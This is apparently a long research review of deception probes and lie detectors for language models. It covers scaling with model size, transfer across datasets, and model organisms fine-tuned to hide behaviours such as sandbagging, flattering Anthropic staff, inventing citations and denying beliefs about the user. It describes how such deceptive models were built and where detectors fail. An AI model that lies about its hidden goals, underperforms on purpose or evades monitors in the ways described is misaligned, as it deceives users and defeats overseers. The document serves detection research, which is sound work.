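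All the correlations are statistically significant (p ≤ 0.031), but the 31 models are not independent. Alibaba made 11 of them and Google made six, and models from one developer share data and training methods. Cooney and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the lie labels may be wrong. If smaller models ignore instructions to lie more often, as the results on deceptive arguments suggest, wrong labels would lower their scores more than those of larger models and make the trend look steeper.

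### Capability and parameter count

The trend against the index could reflect size, capability or something that changes along with them. Individual models help to separate these. The last two columns give balanced accuracy:

| Model | Total parameters | Index | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
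| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 122 billion | 42 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 1 trillion | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The Apollo probe scores 0.84 on both Llama 3.3 70B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which has about 14 times as many parameters and the highest index score in the study. The probe scores higher on a model with 4 billion parameters. Its best score, 0.95, is on two models of about 30 billion parameters and on Z.ai's much larger GLM-4.7.

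The two 4B models are the clearest evidence that something other than parameter count affects how well probes work. Qwen3.5 4B has nearly twice the index score of Qwen3 4B, and the Apollo probe does 25 points better on it. But probes don't always work better on more capable models. Qwen3.6 27B is more capable than Qwen3.5 27B, and the probe does 11 points worse on it. The same happens between successive versions of Kimi (0.89 for K2.5 and 0.84 for K2.6) and of GLM (0.95, 0.94 and 0.91 for versions 4.7, 5 and 5.1).

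Grouping all 32 models by total parameters gives a better idea of the effect of size. The table shows the median balanced accuracy in each group. The unrelated-questions classifier has no result for three of the models.

| Total parameters | Models | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 14 billion | 8 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 20 to 35 billion | 11 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
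| 70 billion to 1 trillion | 13 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Every detector improves by 5 to 8 points from the first group to the second. Scores change by 2 points or less from the second group to the third, although the models are many times larger. The first gain could partly reflect the models' age, since five of the eight smallest belong to older generations (Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3). Within Gemma 4, however, the Apollo probe's score rises with each increase in model size, from 0.79 to 0.83, 0.91 and 0.95. In Qwen3 it rises from 0.64 at 4B to 0.87 at 14B, then falls to 0.74 at 32B.

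Scores don't follow the number of active parameters any more consistently than they follow total size. The mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3, with 30 billion parameters and 3 billion active, scores 0.86, well above the ordinary 32B model. In Qwen3.5, the ordinary 27B model scores higher than both mixture-of-experts models, which have 35 and 122 billion parameters.

A probe's score also depends on its training data. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used separate training prompts for different types of deception, and on every test set at least one of the resulting probes beat the standard one. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on these more varied data and tested it on the same models. The median score fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81, but the scores of some models changed much more. Qwen3.5 27B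 fell from 0.95 to 0.82 and Qwen3.6 27B rose from 0.84 to 0.92, which reversed their order. A gap of 0.10 between two models' scores is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the models themselves.

The retrained probe also gives different results for the largest models. Its medians for the three size groups are 0.77, 0.82 and 0.87, so it keeps improving beyond 35 billion parameters. Whether probes level off at that size depends on the training data, and the evidence for a plateau is weaker than it appears from the table. The evidence that accuracy falls in larger models is weaker still, because the decline appears only in the highest-scoring models of a few families.

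The unrelated-questions classifier uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", yet it does nearly as well as the two activation probes in every size group. When Cooney and colleagues gave it activations instead of probabilities, its median accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76. For prompted lies, then, access to the activations has little advantage over a set of questions that take little compute, at least for a probe that uses a single layer.

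### Why the smallest models give contradictory results

Studies disagree most about models of one to four billion parameters. *Caught in the Act* found that probes did no better than chance at 1.5 billion parameters. Cooney and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 0.79 with the Apollo probe on the smallest Gemma 4 model, which has about 2 billion parameters. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data for a probe on the 1B Gemma 3 model.

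Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what researchers call deception. When a system prompt tells the model to lie, a probe can score well by detecting that instruction, whether or not the model represents what is true. Even a tiny model represents the text it has just read. In the Gemma 3 models, the score is already above 0.98 in the first fifth of the layers, where a model has done little more than process the words of the prompt.

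An argument for a wrong answer is harder to recognise. Arguments for right and wrong answers can look alike, and what separates them is whether the answer is correct. The probe can find that in the activations only if the model knows it. Suppose a model knows the right answer to a share k of the questions, and the probe is always right on those and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

k + (1 − k) / 2 = (1 + k) / 2

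By a crude estimate, an accuracy of 50% means that the model knows none of the answers, 80% means that it knows 60% of them, and 90% means that it knows 80%. A rise in accuracy with size could therefore come entirely from larger models knowing more, with no change in how they represent deception. The questions about ethics and public relations make this problem worse for small models, because the right answer is often a matter of judgement. Cooney and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly. The filters in *Caught in the Act* assess the questions and the arguments, but not what the model knows.

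Probe performance should therefore rise most steeply with model size on tasks that demand more understanding. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this, using probes to find the steps at which an AI agent works on a hidden side task. Across nine open models, every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family.

The studies also use different measures, so an AUROC of 0.998, a balanced accuracy of 0.79 and a plain accuracy of 50% can't be compared directly. When Cooney and colleagues ran the Apollo probe on prompted lies in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, it had a median AUROC of 0.91 but a balanced accuracy of 0.85. In a model with 2 billion parameters, a misplaced threshold might make balanced accuracy understate how well a probe separates lies from honest answers to a similar extent. But a different measure would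 not turn chance accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters into the near-perfect score at 1 billion, so the kind of deception must account for most of that gap.

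## Whether a deception probe works on data it was not trained on

A deception probe is only useful as a monitor if it catches lies unlike those in its training data, because nobody can collect labelled examples of every lie a model might tell. Most probes do this badly. A probe that separates lies from honest answers almost perfectly on one dataset often does little better than guessing on another, and sometimes scores honest answers higher than lies. This happens in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. It is less clear whether the problem gets worse as models grow, because the results also depend on which layer the probe reads and what data it was trained on.

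### Four sizes of Gemma 3

The best comparison by size is in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, for which Sachin Kumar trained probes on the Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Kumar used three datasets:

- Instructed lies: the model answers factual questions under a system prompt that asks for either honest answers or deliberately false ones.
- Role-play: the model plays a character in a conversation that calls for deception.
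- Contradicted beliefs: the model's stated answer contradicts what it appears to believe. These examples come from a benchmark called MASK.

A fourth dataset, on sandbagging, came to nothing because Kumar's checks left at most one usable example per model.

The probes are logistic regressions on the activation at the last token of the model's answer. On held-out instructed lies, a probe trained on the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size. Kumar then tested each probe on the two datasets it had not seen. These are the AUROCs in the 27B model:

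| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

Of the six transfers, only the one from role-play to instructed lies is clearly better than guessing, and two of the others are strongly reversed. The smaller models also fail to transfer reliably:

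| Gemma 3 model | Instructed lies, same dataset | Average of the six transfers | Lowest transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.532 | 0.217 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.545 | 0.215 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.575 | 0.433 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.418 | 0.147 |

Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. The averages don't show this, since they rise slightly up to 12B and fall only at 27B. Individual results also vary widely between sizes. The probe trained on instructed lies scored about 0.22 on contradicted beliefs at 1B and 4B, then 0.753 at 12B and 0.147 at 27B. Given this much variation, one low average at the largest size is weak evidence of a trend.

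Some of the failures could come from reading the wrong layer, because Kumar read each probe at the layer that was best for its training data. To test this, Kumar retrained the 12B and 27B probes at the layer that was best for the test data. Average transfer fell from 0.711 to 0.663 at 12B and from 0.602 to 0.574 at 27B, so matching the layer to the test data didn't help.

But the two starting figures should equal the averages of the transfer results, 0.575 and 0.418. Either one set of numbers contains an error or the two sets cover different pairs. If the transfer results and the retrained figures are both right, retraining at the other layer raised the average by 0.09 at 12B and 0.16 at 27B, which would reverse Kumar's conclusion about layers. Even then, the average would be far below the near-perfect scores within each dataset.

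### Why a reversed ranking is worse than no detector

An AUROC of 0.147 means that a randomly chosen honest answer scores higher than a randomly chosen lie 85% of the time. The bell-curve formula from the previous section, AUROC = Φ(d / √2), gives d ≈ −1.48, so the average lie scores about one and a half standard deviations below the average honest answer.

If someone sets the threshold so that the probe flags 20% of honest answers, it will be 0.84 standard deviations above the honest average and 0.84 + 1.48 = 2.32 above the average for lies. Only about 1% of lies score that high, whereas flagging answers at random at the same rate would catch 20% of them. Reviewers using the reversed probe would spend nearly all their time on honest answers, and the lies would look like the safest replies.

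Reversing the sign of the scores would raise the AUROC from 0.147 to 0.853, but knowing that the sign needs reversing requires labelled lies from the new dataset. Neither sign works on both datasets, because the reversed 27B probe would have an AUROC of 0 on instructed lies, where the original had an AUROC of 1.

### Pirates, poets and the choice of layer

Kumar also kept the task of instructed lying and changed only the style of the answers. The system prompt told the model to write like a pirate, Shakespeare, a five-year-old or a robot, or to be formal, slangy, poetic or sarcastic. Each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers. Across the eight styles, the probe trained on the plain data had an average AUROC of 0.652 at 1B, 0.759 at 4B, 0.609 at 12B and 0.485 at 27B.

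From 4B upwards, the probe gets worse as the model gets larger, a pattern called inverse scaling. Kumar attributes this to larger models following the style instruction more faithfully, which overwrites the surface cues that the probe learned to use.

To see whether better training data would fix this, Kumar added answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the training data of the 4B and 27B probes and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles rose to 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. Kumar concludes that the inverse scaling came entirely from narrow training data.

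The study's own figures point to another cause. For the second experiment, Kumar trained a new probe on plain data alone as a comparison, and it did far better than the first one. These are the averages on the four unseen styles:

| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training data, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Plain training data, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Plain data plus four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

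At 27B, about seven eighths of the recovery came without varied training data. Kumar attributes the difference between the two plain probes to the layer, because the second experiment selected layer 34 of 62 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, the 27B model is no more fragile than the 4B model. So the collapse at 27B seems to depend mostly on the choice of layer, and varied training data adds another 0.06.

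The change of layer is also an incomplete explanation. In the robotic style, the plain 27B probe's score rose from 0.429 to 0.998, a surprisingly large change for a move of seven layers. The 4B scores also rose between the experiments, which Kumar doesn't explain. Some other difference between the two runs may be involved. Until someone repeats the test at every layer and size, the figures don't support a claim that probes become more fragile as models grow.

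### Does the study rule out a single direction?

Kumar writes that the results decisively reject the idea that one direction encodes deception. One of the main arguments uses principal components, which are perpendicular axes ordered by how much a set of activations varies along them. A probe that used only the first component had an AUROC of 0.609 to 0.804, depending on the model. With five components, it reached at least 0.908 in every model.

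This shows that the axis of greatest variation isn't the deception direction, but another single direction could still separate lies from honest answers. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first depends on the topic of the question and has a variance of 100. The second has a variance of 1 within each class, and its mean is 4 higher for lies than for honest answers. The first principal component is the topic coordinate, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The second coordinate alone gives an AUROC of Φ(4 / √2), or about 0.998.

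An ordinary logistic probe uses a single direction, because its score depends only on the dot product w·h. In the same study, this probe scored 0.998 or more on the same data at every model size, so one direction is enough to detect instructed lies.

Kumar also looked for structure in the differences between each deceptive activation and its honest partner. He compared the variance along each principal component of these differences with a baseline made by flipping the signs of randomly chosen differences. No component had more variance than the baseline in any model, and Kumar takes this to mean that the signal is spread over many weak features.

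However, this test can hardly detect a consistent direction. Suppose that along some direction the difference is exactly 2 for every pair, so its variance is 0. After random sign flips, about half the differences are −2, and the variance rises to about 4. A perfectly consistent deception direction would therefore fall far below the baseline. If the calculation doesn't subtract the mean first, both variances are 4, and the direction still doesn't beat the baseline.

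The transfer failures are better evidence against a single deception direction. If one direction represented every kind of deception and probes reliably found it, a probe trained on role-play should also work on contradicted beliefs, but at 27B it ranks deceptive examples of that kind below honest ones. The failure could also come from how the probe was trained, as it did for the truth probes that reversed on negated statements.

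Ying and colleagues separated general from specific directions in Llama 3.3 70B by training a probe on all the datasets, removing its direction from the activations, and repeating this several times with a new probe. The first direction classified every dataset with an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00. After they removed the shared directions, a probe trained on a single dataset still worked on that dataset but was close to chance on the others. So general and specific directions can exist in the same model, and failed transfer between two datasets doesn't rule out a general direction.

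### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

Models don't always lie when a prompt tells them to. In Kumar's data, 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive responses contained the correct answer. For example, when the 4B model was told to answer falsely and asked which mammal builds a lodge, it named the beaver.

This makes it possible to check what the probe detects. If it detects false answers, it should do no better than guessing on questions where the model gave the right answer under both prompts. Kumar split the test questions into those where the lie succeeded and those where it failed, with these AUROCs:

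| Model | Lie succeeded | Lie failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The probe works equally well whether or not the model lied. Kumar acknowledges that it may simply detect that the model is running under a deceptive prompt. It could also detect an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The check for successful lies is crude because it only looks for the exact reference answer. For example, it counted a reply that set the musical *South Pacific* in "World War II" as a lie because the reference said "WWII". Such errors put true answers among the successful lies, so they can't explain the near-perfect scores on the failed ones.

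*Rift* (2026) reports that, in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, probes trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, had an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about another, such as science. Every lie in the experiment followed the same template, so a probe that detects the prompt would also transfer easily between subjects. The paper notes that the probe may have learned the template.

If probes mostly detect instructions to deceive, they could still flag a model that an operator has told to deceive its users, but they would be much less useful against a model that lies without being told to.

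### Reversed rankings in models of 1 to 9 billion parameters

An independent August 2026 replication of the Apollo work includes sandbagging, which Kumar's comparison lacks. It used five small models, Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. For each model, it tested probes trained on one of Apollo's three sets of responses (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging) on the other two. Each probe used a layer a little over a quarter of the way up the network, as Apollo's did.

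When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 transfers to a different dataset, the average was 0.468, and 11 of the 30 were below 0.5. The probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging responses backwards in all five models, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. The lowest and highest of these came from the largest Llama and the largest Gemma, so the reversal doesn't follow model size. The other 25 transfers averaged about 0.52, which is still close to guessing.

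The reversal may be partly due to format, since the role-play responses are free conversation and the sandbagging responses are answers to multiple-choice questions. Within the sandbagging data, even the 1B model's probe scored 0.99 or more, which suggests that a simple feature of the text is enough to predict the label. There is no reason to expect a probe that relies on such a feature in one dataset to work in the other.

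The bigger problem for a comparison by size is that Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses, and the small models only processed them as input. A 1B model given a deliberately wrong answer to a hard question may be unable to distinguish it from a correct one, and it made no decision to deceive anyone. The label "deceptive" describes the 70B model's behaviour, but the probe has to detect that behaviour from another model's activations.

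In a 2025 study of probes for eight model behaviours, Kirch and colleagues found that training on off-policy data, meaning text the model under study didn't write, can make probes generalise worse. Deception also had the largest drop in AUROC of the eight when the domain of the data changed. The 0.468 result therefore doesn't show that small models represent deception less generally, because probes might do better on lies the same models wrote themselves.

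The reversal is also not stable across studies. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested the same transfer from role-play to sandbagging in the same 8B Llama and got 0.606, where the replication got 0.157. They read layer 15, about halfway up the network, and their datasets have different numbers of honest and deceptive examples. Either difference could affect the score, and direct evidence from a 70B model shows that the choice of layer can reverse a ranking.

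### Transfer in 70B models

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, using lies from Liars' Bench that each model had itself told. For Llama 3.3 70B, they trained middle-layer probes on each of six datasets. The average AUROC was 0.983 on a probe's own dataset and 0.732 on the other five. In six of the 30 transfers, the AUROC was below 0.5.

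That is much better than the 0.468 in the small models and the 0.418 in Gemma 3 27B, but the datasets, layers and authors of the text all differ. The team's average transfer for Qwen 2.5 72B was only 0.559, which is a reason not to credit size for the improvement. Two models of almost the same size differ by 0.17, more than the largest gap between any two sizes of Gemma 3. Each model has its own test sets, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

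Nearly all the lies in the harm-pressure knowledge set are denials, in which the model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown that it does. At layer 20, a probe trained on simple pairs of honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 0.109 on this set, which means it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. This reversal was absent at layer 40, the middle of the network, where the AUROC was 0.936.

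The 0.936 looks less impressive given how the replies are worded. Most honest answers in this set claim to know the answer and most lies deny knowing it, so a rule that only checks whether the reply is a denial reaches 0.916 without using activations. For random directions in the residual stream, the range that contains 95% of the scores extends up to 0.926.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore also compared only replies that consist of the exact sentence "I do not know the answer," some of which are lies and some true. The probe scored 0.779 on these, and the range for random directions reached 0.733. The probe may still detect something about whether the model knows the answer, but most of its 0.936 score probably comes from the wording of the replies. Although the probe ranked the answers in the set well, it flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to everyday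 instructions.

### What better training data can fix

Most training sets for deception probes pair an honest instruction with a deceptive one. The study of targeted training prompts from the previous section, since retitled *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts in the training statements, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice among three layers explained only 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%, so the instruction pair matters about as much in the larger model.

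The small effect of the layer may be compatible with the reversals above, because a layer that makes little difference on average can still reverse the ranking on one kind of lie. The team also tried only three layers on Gemma, and measured the variation on a validation set from three datasets.

They then tested probes on ten datasets of responses that Gemma 2 9B wrote. The average AUROC was 0.689 with Apollo's standard prompts and 0.721 with the single best alternative. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset from a set of 16, each aimed at a different type of deception, raised the average to 0.797. The gains varied widely by dataset. On lies told under pressure about facts the model knows, a prompt about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. On a dataset where a prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, the standard probe already scored 0.984 and the best alternative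 scored 0.985.

The 0.797 is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues picked each prompt after seeing its score on the test data. As a check, they chose the best prompt on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It ranked first there in 45% of cases, against about 6% by chance, so matching prompts to datasets works better than chance but often misses the best prompt. Matching also requires knowing in advance what kind of lie to look for.

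The unevenness helps explain why Cooney and colleagues saw no benefit from training the Apollo probe on these more varied prompts. The prompted lies in their test are similar to those the probe already catches when trained on the standard prompts, so there was little to gain.

Yoo and Skapars kept the training data and changed which parts of the activation the probe could use. They trained on role-play responses in Llama 3.1 8B, found the 100 largest principal components of the training activations, and looked for a small subset that made the probe transfer. One search added components one at a time, keeping whichever most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset. It needed only 8 to 15 components:

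| Test dataset | All activations | Components chosen with target labels | Components chosen from descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report to a manager | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

The probe's weights came from role-play data in all three cases. The role-play data therefore contain the directions needed to detect sandbagging, but ordinary training gave those directions the wrong weights. The components that the ordinary probe relied on most were the ones that didn't transfer.

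The search needs labelled lies from the target dataset, so it only shows what is possible. The method behind the last column doesn't need them. A language model read the training examples at each end of every component, described how the two groups differed, and rated how likely the component was to help with deception in other settings. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the highest rating twice, including one that contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. Using these components closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. The experiment covers one model and one training set, so it can't show whether the method works better or worse at other model sizes.

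For a 70B model, the most direct ways to improve a probe's performance on new data are to train it on more kinds of lies and on lies in the model's own words. In Al Zami and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on five datasets together and tested on the sixth had an average AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. Training on 3,285 of Llama's own answers, labelled by whether the model believed them, raised the average AUROC on five test sets by 0.100 over a probe trained on the usual instruction pairs. The two training sets also differ in content, so the gain can't all be credited to using the model's own answers.

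The researchers also proposed a method that needs no labelled lies. They had each model play honest and deceptive characters, and used the difference between the mean activations of the two groups as the direction. In Llama, this direction transferred with an average AUROC of 0.916, well above the probes trained on a single dataset. It also outperformed those probes in Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B, but in Qwen 2.5 72B it scored 0.453, below their 0.559. Getting Qwen to stay in character more often did not fix the low score.

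These gains are in how well a detector ranks answers, but flagging lies is still difficult. When Al Zami and colleagues set each dataset's threshold to flag 1% of its honest answers, all six detectors they compared caught fewer than half of the lies in each of the four models.

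## Probes on lies instilled by training

Most tests of deception probes use lies that a prompt asks for. A model that learned a hidden goal in training would lie without such an instruction in its context, and those are the lies a safety team would most want to catch. Probes seem to do much worse on them. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) trained 27-billion-parameter models to lie, two of the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning did little better than chance at their preset thresholds. It is less clear how much of this drop in performance comes from the training itself, and whether it changes with model size.

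### When a trained falsehood is a lie

A model lies only when it asserts something it believes to be false. Before prompting a model to lie, researchers can use a neutral prompt to find out what it believes, but fine-tuning may change the belief as well as the answer. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green. The model would give the same answer whether it still believes that the sky is blue and is lying, has come to believe that the sky is green, or has learned to produce the word "green" in that context as a reflex, unconnected to anything else it represents about the sky.

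Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) compare a lie trained in as a reflex to deception in animals in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. An opossum misleads predators by playing dead, but it does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something, and would act differently if the opponent were likely to see through it. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

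A reflex and a deliberate lie may have little in common inside the model, so the difference matters when testing detectors. A probe that misses the wrong answers given to Alice may be working correctly, since the model may hold no belief that those answers contradict. Catching them isn't proof of lie detection either, because the probe may only have learned to recognise the name.

Smith and colleagues had hoped to avoid this problem by fine-tuning, for example by training a model on invented documents until it believes a chosen fact. They concluded that this mostly doesn't work, because someone still has to check that the model believes the fact, and the ways of checking are the same as for any other model. Training the model to hide its belief more firmly makes checking harder, because it removes the behaviour that would have revealed the belief.

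Verifying test cases for lie detectors is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues discuss in their AISI study, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. So researchers can only build verified test cases from lies that some method can already detect, and results on these cases may be too optimistic about lies that no method can detect.

### Liars' Bench and other fine-tuned models

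Researchers call a model that they have deliberately trained to have a known bad behaviour a model organism. Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, tests lie detectors on both prompted lies and model organisms. It uses Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The trained lies include these:

- All four models learned to assume that the user has a particular gender, and to deny knowing it when asked.
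- All four learned to do badly on a set of yes/no questions when the prompt contained a phrase from a certain family of phrases.
- Llama also learned to follow an instruction written in an encoded form while denying that it could decode it.

According to Cooney and colleagues, probes like Apollo's and the classifier based on unrelated questions both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. These results are weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the four models come from four developers and fall into two narrow size groups.

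It's also hard to tell whether the detectors failed or some of the models weren't lying. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open model organisms, including those in Liars' Bench, and judged that none had strong enough evidence of what the models believed to support confident claims about lie detection. The developers of three families had checked only that the trained behaviour appeared. The developers of one set of sandbagging models wrote that these models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Among the open models, the gender models had the best evidence, because their developers had tested them on questions where gender matters but nobody asks about it.

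The choice of base model is another reason for doubt. Many of these model organisms started from Llama 3.3 70B, and AISI found that the ordinary version of this model often claims to have hidden goals. In one test of 22 yes/no questions, it falsely confessed on four or five (the paper gives the total as four but lists five). It said that it had a hidden objective and a goal it was not supposed to disclose to users, but it denied having a "secret objective", so its answers are poor evidence of any belief.

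The other two tests gave similar results. Llama falsely confessed to each of four hidden behaviours on 17.5 to 20% of the questions about that behaviour, compared with 0 to 2.5% for two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. On 11 questions about sandbagging, the numbers of false confessions were:

| Model | False confessions out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 |
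| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 |

The larger Llama does better than the smaller one, but three models from other developers make no mistakes, and two of those are much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. Training seems to matter more than size here.

If a model can't report reliably on itself before fine-tuning, its denials afterwards may not contradict anything it believes. This weakens the labels in earlier studies that counted such denials as lies. A model organism that AISI examined shows how unreliable self-reports can be. It was trained to have the objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score its answers. It denied this training, as a liar would, but it also claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had trained into it. These results show that Llama's answers to direct questions are a poor way to find out whether it has beliefs about itself,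 though they don't prove that it has none.

### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues therefore built their own model organisms from two reasoning models, Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B. They chose seven hidden behaviours:

- The model dodges or reframes requests that could increase animal suffering, such as requests for meat recipes.
- It gives only praise when the person asking for feedback appears to work at Anthropic.
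- It invents academic citations when it answers questions about AI safety.
- It subtly promotes itself over other models.
- It believes that the user is female, and tailors its answers accordingly.
- It believes that the user is male, and does the same.
- It deliberately makes mistakes on mathematics questions in English, but not in other languages.

Seven behaviours in two models would make 14, but one version based on Qwen3.5 didn't lie consistently enough to use, which leaves 13.

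To train each model, the team wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its answers. The base model then answered about 2,000 questions under this prompt, along with some ordinary trivia. A second language model made small edits to the answers, and the team discarded any answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the remaining answers, which produced a model that behaves as though the prompt were still there.

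These models' reasoning explicitly mentions the hidden belief. When the user asks a "female" model whether it believes they are male or female, it reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender. But fine-tuning also trained the reasoning text, so the reasoning could be as automatic as the denial.

The team also tested the gender and mathematics models on new kinds of questions that depend on the belief without mentioning it. One is a request to translate a short first-person account of a trip to the bakery into French. French marks the speaker's gender in phrases like "I went" and "I was pleased", so a model that believes the user is a woman should write "allée" and "contente" instead of "allé" and "content". On average, the gender models based on Qwen3.5 acted on the trained belief in 60% of such cases, and those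 based on Qwen3.6 did so in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions, including a puzzle presented as part of a hedge-fund interview.

The Liars' Bench model trained to believe that the user is male assumed a male user 49% of the time. An earlier model trained to believe that the user is female assumed a male user 23% of the time. Even a model with a firm belief about the user's gender wouldn't reach 100%, because many of the questions have acceptable answers that don't depend on gender.

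The evidence of belief is stronger for the female versions than for the male ones. Translators often use the masculine form when they know nothing about the speaker, so a male version could answer some of these questions correctly without any belief about the user. The held-out tests also cover only six of the 13 models (four gender models and two mathematics models). For the other seven, the evidence is the reasoning text, which the team had selected and trained the models to produce.

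### How far detection falls

To test the detectors, Cooney and colleagues asked each model directly about its hidden behaviour, expecting a lie, and about other things, expecting an honest answer. For example, they asked a gender model whether it knew the user's gender, and also whether it knew the user's age or hair colour.

Lies instilled by training are a harder test for a probe than the trivia questions used for prompted lies. "I don't know your gender" and "I don't know your age" are nearly the same reply, and no system prompt tells the model to be honest in one case and lie in the other. The probe has to detect that the model knows one of these things and not the other.

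The team used the same four detectors as in their comparison of 31 models. They retrained the two probes and the unrelated-questions classifier on each model organism, so the drop can't come from using an old probe on a model that fine-tuning has changed. The table gives medians for prompted lies in the two 27B models and for the trained lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
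|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The scores on prompted lies are less certain than the scores on lies instilled by training. In the same study's results for individual models, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 and 0.88 on prompted lies in the two base models, which doesn't fit the reported median of 0.81. The unrelated questions scored 0.76 and 0.80, which doesn't fit the reported 0.85. The paper doesn't explain the difference. All three detectors get worse on either set of figures, but the Did-You-Lie probe's score may have dropped considerably more than the table suggests.

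Part of the drop comes from thresholds. In the bell-curve model used earlier, where AUROC = Φ(d / √2), the best threshold is halfway between the two centres and gives

balanced accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

An AUROC of 0.75 gives d ≈ 0.95 and a best possible balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The Apollo probe got 0.52, so a better threshold could have recovered roughly half of its loss. The Did-You-Lie probe got 0.65, close to the limit. The two probes rank the trained lies equally well, and the Did-You-Lie probe's advantage comes almost entirely from a threshold that still worked after the fine-tuning. The unrelated-questions detector has an AUROC of 0.62, which allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.59 at best, so it has lost most of its information.

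The fourth detector, the judge that reads the model's reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, by far the best result. But the team built the models in a way that favours this detector. They told the base model to reason openly about the hidden behaviour and discarded the examples in which it didn't, so most lies come with a written admission. A model that acquired a hidden goal in some other way might never write it down.

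### Fine-tuning or the kind of lie

The trained lies differ from the trivia lies in two ways: nobody is prompting the model to lie, and the lie is about the model itself. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues gave the original gender prompts to the ordinary Qwen3.5 27B, without fine-tuning it. The behaviour is then about the same as in the trained gender models, but a prompt produces it:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
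|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.85 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.51 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
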